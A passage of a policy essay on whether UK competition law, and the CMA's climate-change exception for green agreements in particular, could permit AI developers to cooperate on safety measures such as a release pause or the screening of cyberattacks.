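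Suppose instead that all the leading developers agreed not to release a more capable model for six months. They could still compete on the price of existing models, but not on improving capability, which matters most to many customers. LexBlog reports that the CMA's final guidance on environmental agreements requires "meaningful" competition to remain and accepts that companies may eliminate competition for a limited time. Developers could argue that six months is a limited time. A critic would answer that leading developers have sometimes released several models in six months, and that a company about to overtake its rivals could lose its chance.

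The pause would be harder to justify under the other conditions too. It would harm customers considerably, and the developers would have to show that none of them could make its own model safe before release. They would also have to explain how they would use the six months, since delay alone does not make a model safer.

### How the CMA treats climate agreements

The CMA takes a wider view of benefits for climate change agreements, which are agreements that help to combat climate change. In an environmental sustainability agreement, competitors cooperate for a green purpose, such as reducing waste. The CMA published its final guidance on environmental cooperation on 12 October 2023 and summarises it in its *Green agreements guidance*.

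All these agreements must meet the same four conditions. For most of them, the CMA follows the Supreme Court and counts only benefits to consumers of the products concerned, including consumers in a related market if they are largely the same people. For climate change agreements, it instead considers "the totality of the climate change benefits to all UK consumers", as quoted in Sidley's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023).

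Oxera's *Green agreements* explains that benefits to people abroad do not count under the exception, although the CMA assumes that UK consumers gain from lower emissions in other countries. A lawyer quoted in Travel Weekly's *CMA Guidance on Green Agreements only goes so far* adds that companies must show that the climate benefits match or exceed legally binding requirements, or national or international targets.

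The same approach would change some of the results for the screening agreement. The whole £80 million in the middle row of the table would count, so the agreement would pass even if customers would bear only 20% of the loss. It would still fail on the estimate in the bottom row, where the total benefit of £20 million is below the £30 million cost, so the parties would still have to prove the benefits.

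### Whether severe AI risks deserve the same treatment

The best argument for treating severe AI risks in the same way is the CMA's own reasoning. It worried that a business might put off switching to cleaner but more expensive energy unless its competitors did so too. It also thought that counting only customers' benefits would have perverse results. Both points apply to a developer that could prevent cyberattacks on strangers at its own expense. If only customers' benefits count, the law may permit an agreement that makes chatbots slightly better for their users but forbid one that protects millions of other people.

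The wording of the Act is no obvious barrier to justifying a restriction by its safety benefits. Section 9 refers to "consumers" without defining the term, and the CMA needed no new legislation for its approach to climate change. The Supreme Court was also dealing with payment cards, where one group paid more and another received rewards. Developers could argue that protecting the public from a catastrophe is different from favouring one set of customers over another.

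Others have asked the CMA to extend its approach beyond climate change. In its response to the draft, Cleary Gottlieb asked for it to cover all major environmental harm with worldwide effects. Frontier Economics wanted it to cover other environmental agreements, including those that protect human health. Holmes (2023), in a joint response with the environmental law charity ClientEarth, asked the CMA to include other "systemic existential threats", such as the loss of biodiversity. Someone who believes that advanced AI threatens human survival could apply the same phrase to AI.

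But the CMA did not extend the approach even to biodiversity, as Freshfields (2023) noted. According to Macfarlanes, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, had given three reasons for treating climate change as "a special category of threat": the size of the risk, public concern about it, and the binding national and international commitments that UK governments had made. AI developers can make a case on the first two. The third is a much bigger problem because UK law sets a target for net greenhouse gas emissions, whereas the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul are voluntary and let each company choose its own limits.

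There is also no agreed way to measure the benefit. A company that cuts its carbon dioxide emissions by 10,000 tonnes can convert this into pounds using a carbon price, such as the UK Emissions Trading Scheme's. Developers have no comparable way to value a lower risk of catastrophe. They also hold much of the evidence about their own models, so the companies that would gain from weaker competition would often supply the figures used to justify it.

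Consumers have reason to be wary of exceptions to competition law. In *CMA consultation on Draft guidance*, the consumer group Which? broadly supported the balance the CMA struck on the environment but warned against "a harmful weakening of competition law". The danger may be greater in AI, where expensive safety requirements could protect the largest developers from competition by start-ups.

For now, the argument against extending the climate exception to AI safety agreements is stronger. The climate exception is set out in guidance, which a court hearing a customer's claim could reject. Developers who asked a court to apply a similar exception to AI would have no guidance to support them and would face an unfavourable Supreme Court judgment. The CMA could more easily defend a narrow exception for agreements to prevent misuse that causes measurable losses, such as ransomware attacks, than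 one covering every severe risk. Ministers could also use their separate power to exclude particular agreements from Chapter I.

### How developers can ask for the CMA's view

Under the CMA's open-door policy for environmental agreements, a business, trade association or non-governmental organisation that is still unsure after reading the guidance may ask for informal advice before it enters into an agreement. Mayer Brown (2024) reports that the CMA does not expect to take action against agreements that clearly match its examples of lawful cooperation. Those examples include non-binding industry targets, joint awareness campaigns, and projects that none of the companies could carry out alone.

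The CMA publishes its advice, so other companies can learn from it. In the first case, which Freeths' *Green Agreements* (2023, updated January 2024) mentions, the Fairtrade Foundation proposed that grocery retailers make shared long-term commitments to buy more Fairtrade goods. The CMA thought this was unlikely to raise competition concerns. It later gave a similarly favourable answer to the environmental charity WWF about a plan for supermarkets to have their suppliers set emissions targets. Both proposals came from charities that do not compete with the retailers. An independent safety organisation might likewise be better placed than a group of developers to design and present an agreement.

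AI safety as such does not qualify for this policy. Stephenson Harwood's *A "green" light or a cautious approach* explains that agreements with broader social aims come under the Horizontal Guidance. Developers who wanted to work together to make their data centres more energy-efficient could ask for advice on that project, but the policy would not cover an added clause about screening cyberattacks.

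On other subjects, developers can still write to the CMA under its general invitation. The CMA would find it nearly impossible to answer a general question about whether safety cooperation is lawful, so developers would have a better chance of a useful answer if they described a specific agreement, named the alternatives they had rejected and supplied their estimates of cost and benefit.

The CMA can also announce how it will use its enforcement powers in a particular field. In March 2020 it said it would not act against companies for temporary coordination needed to deal with pandemic shortages. In November 2023 it said it would not prioritise investigating drug companies that negotiate, under set conditions, to make combinations of their medicines available to NHS patients.

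A statement of this kind would suit AI safety better than a broad exception. The CMA could describe a few types of agreement, such as sharing urgent warnings or testing for specific dangers, and set conditions for each. It would not have to put a value on a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The statement would reduce the risk of a fine but would not change the law, so a customer who paid more because of an agreement could still sue.
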